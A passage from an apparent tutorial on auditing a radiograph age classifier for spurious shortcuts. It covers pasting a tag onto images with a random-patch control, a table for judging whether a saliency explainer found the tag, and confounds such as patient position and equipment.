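She then measures the outputs, which she must do before she can assign blame. Suppose the tag changes 174 of the 200 answers to "pre-puberty" and the random patch changes 6. The model's spurious score is 0.87, and the control shows that pasting something onto the image explains little of it.

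| Does adding the tag change the output? | Does the map mark the tag? | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, far more than the control | Yes | The model uses the tag, and the explainer found it |
| Yes, far more than the control | No | The model uses the tag, and the explainer missed it |
| No more than the control | Yes | The explainer probably raised a false alarm |
| No more than the control | No | She has no evidence against the model on this feature |

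The last two rows are less certain because the model might use the tag only together with something else, such as a dark background. She can test this by changing both at once. She should also remove real tags from images that have them, since the model may respond differently to a pasted one.

If the output instead depends on something in the body that the radiologist did not outline, her prior knowledge may be incomplete. The engineer can check whether that feature also varies with age at other hospitals, but a shortcut can pass that test too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, and that differences in patients' positions carried over between their datasets. The engineer should therefore compare children of different ages whose radiographs were taken in the same position and with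 the same equipment.
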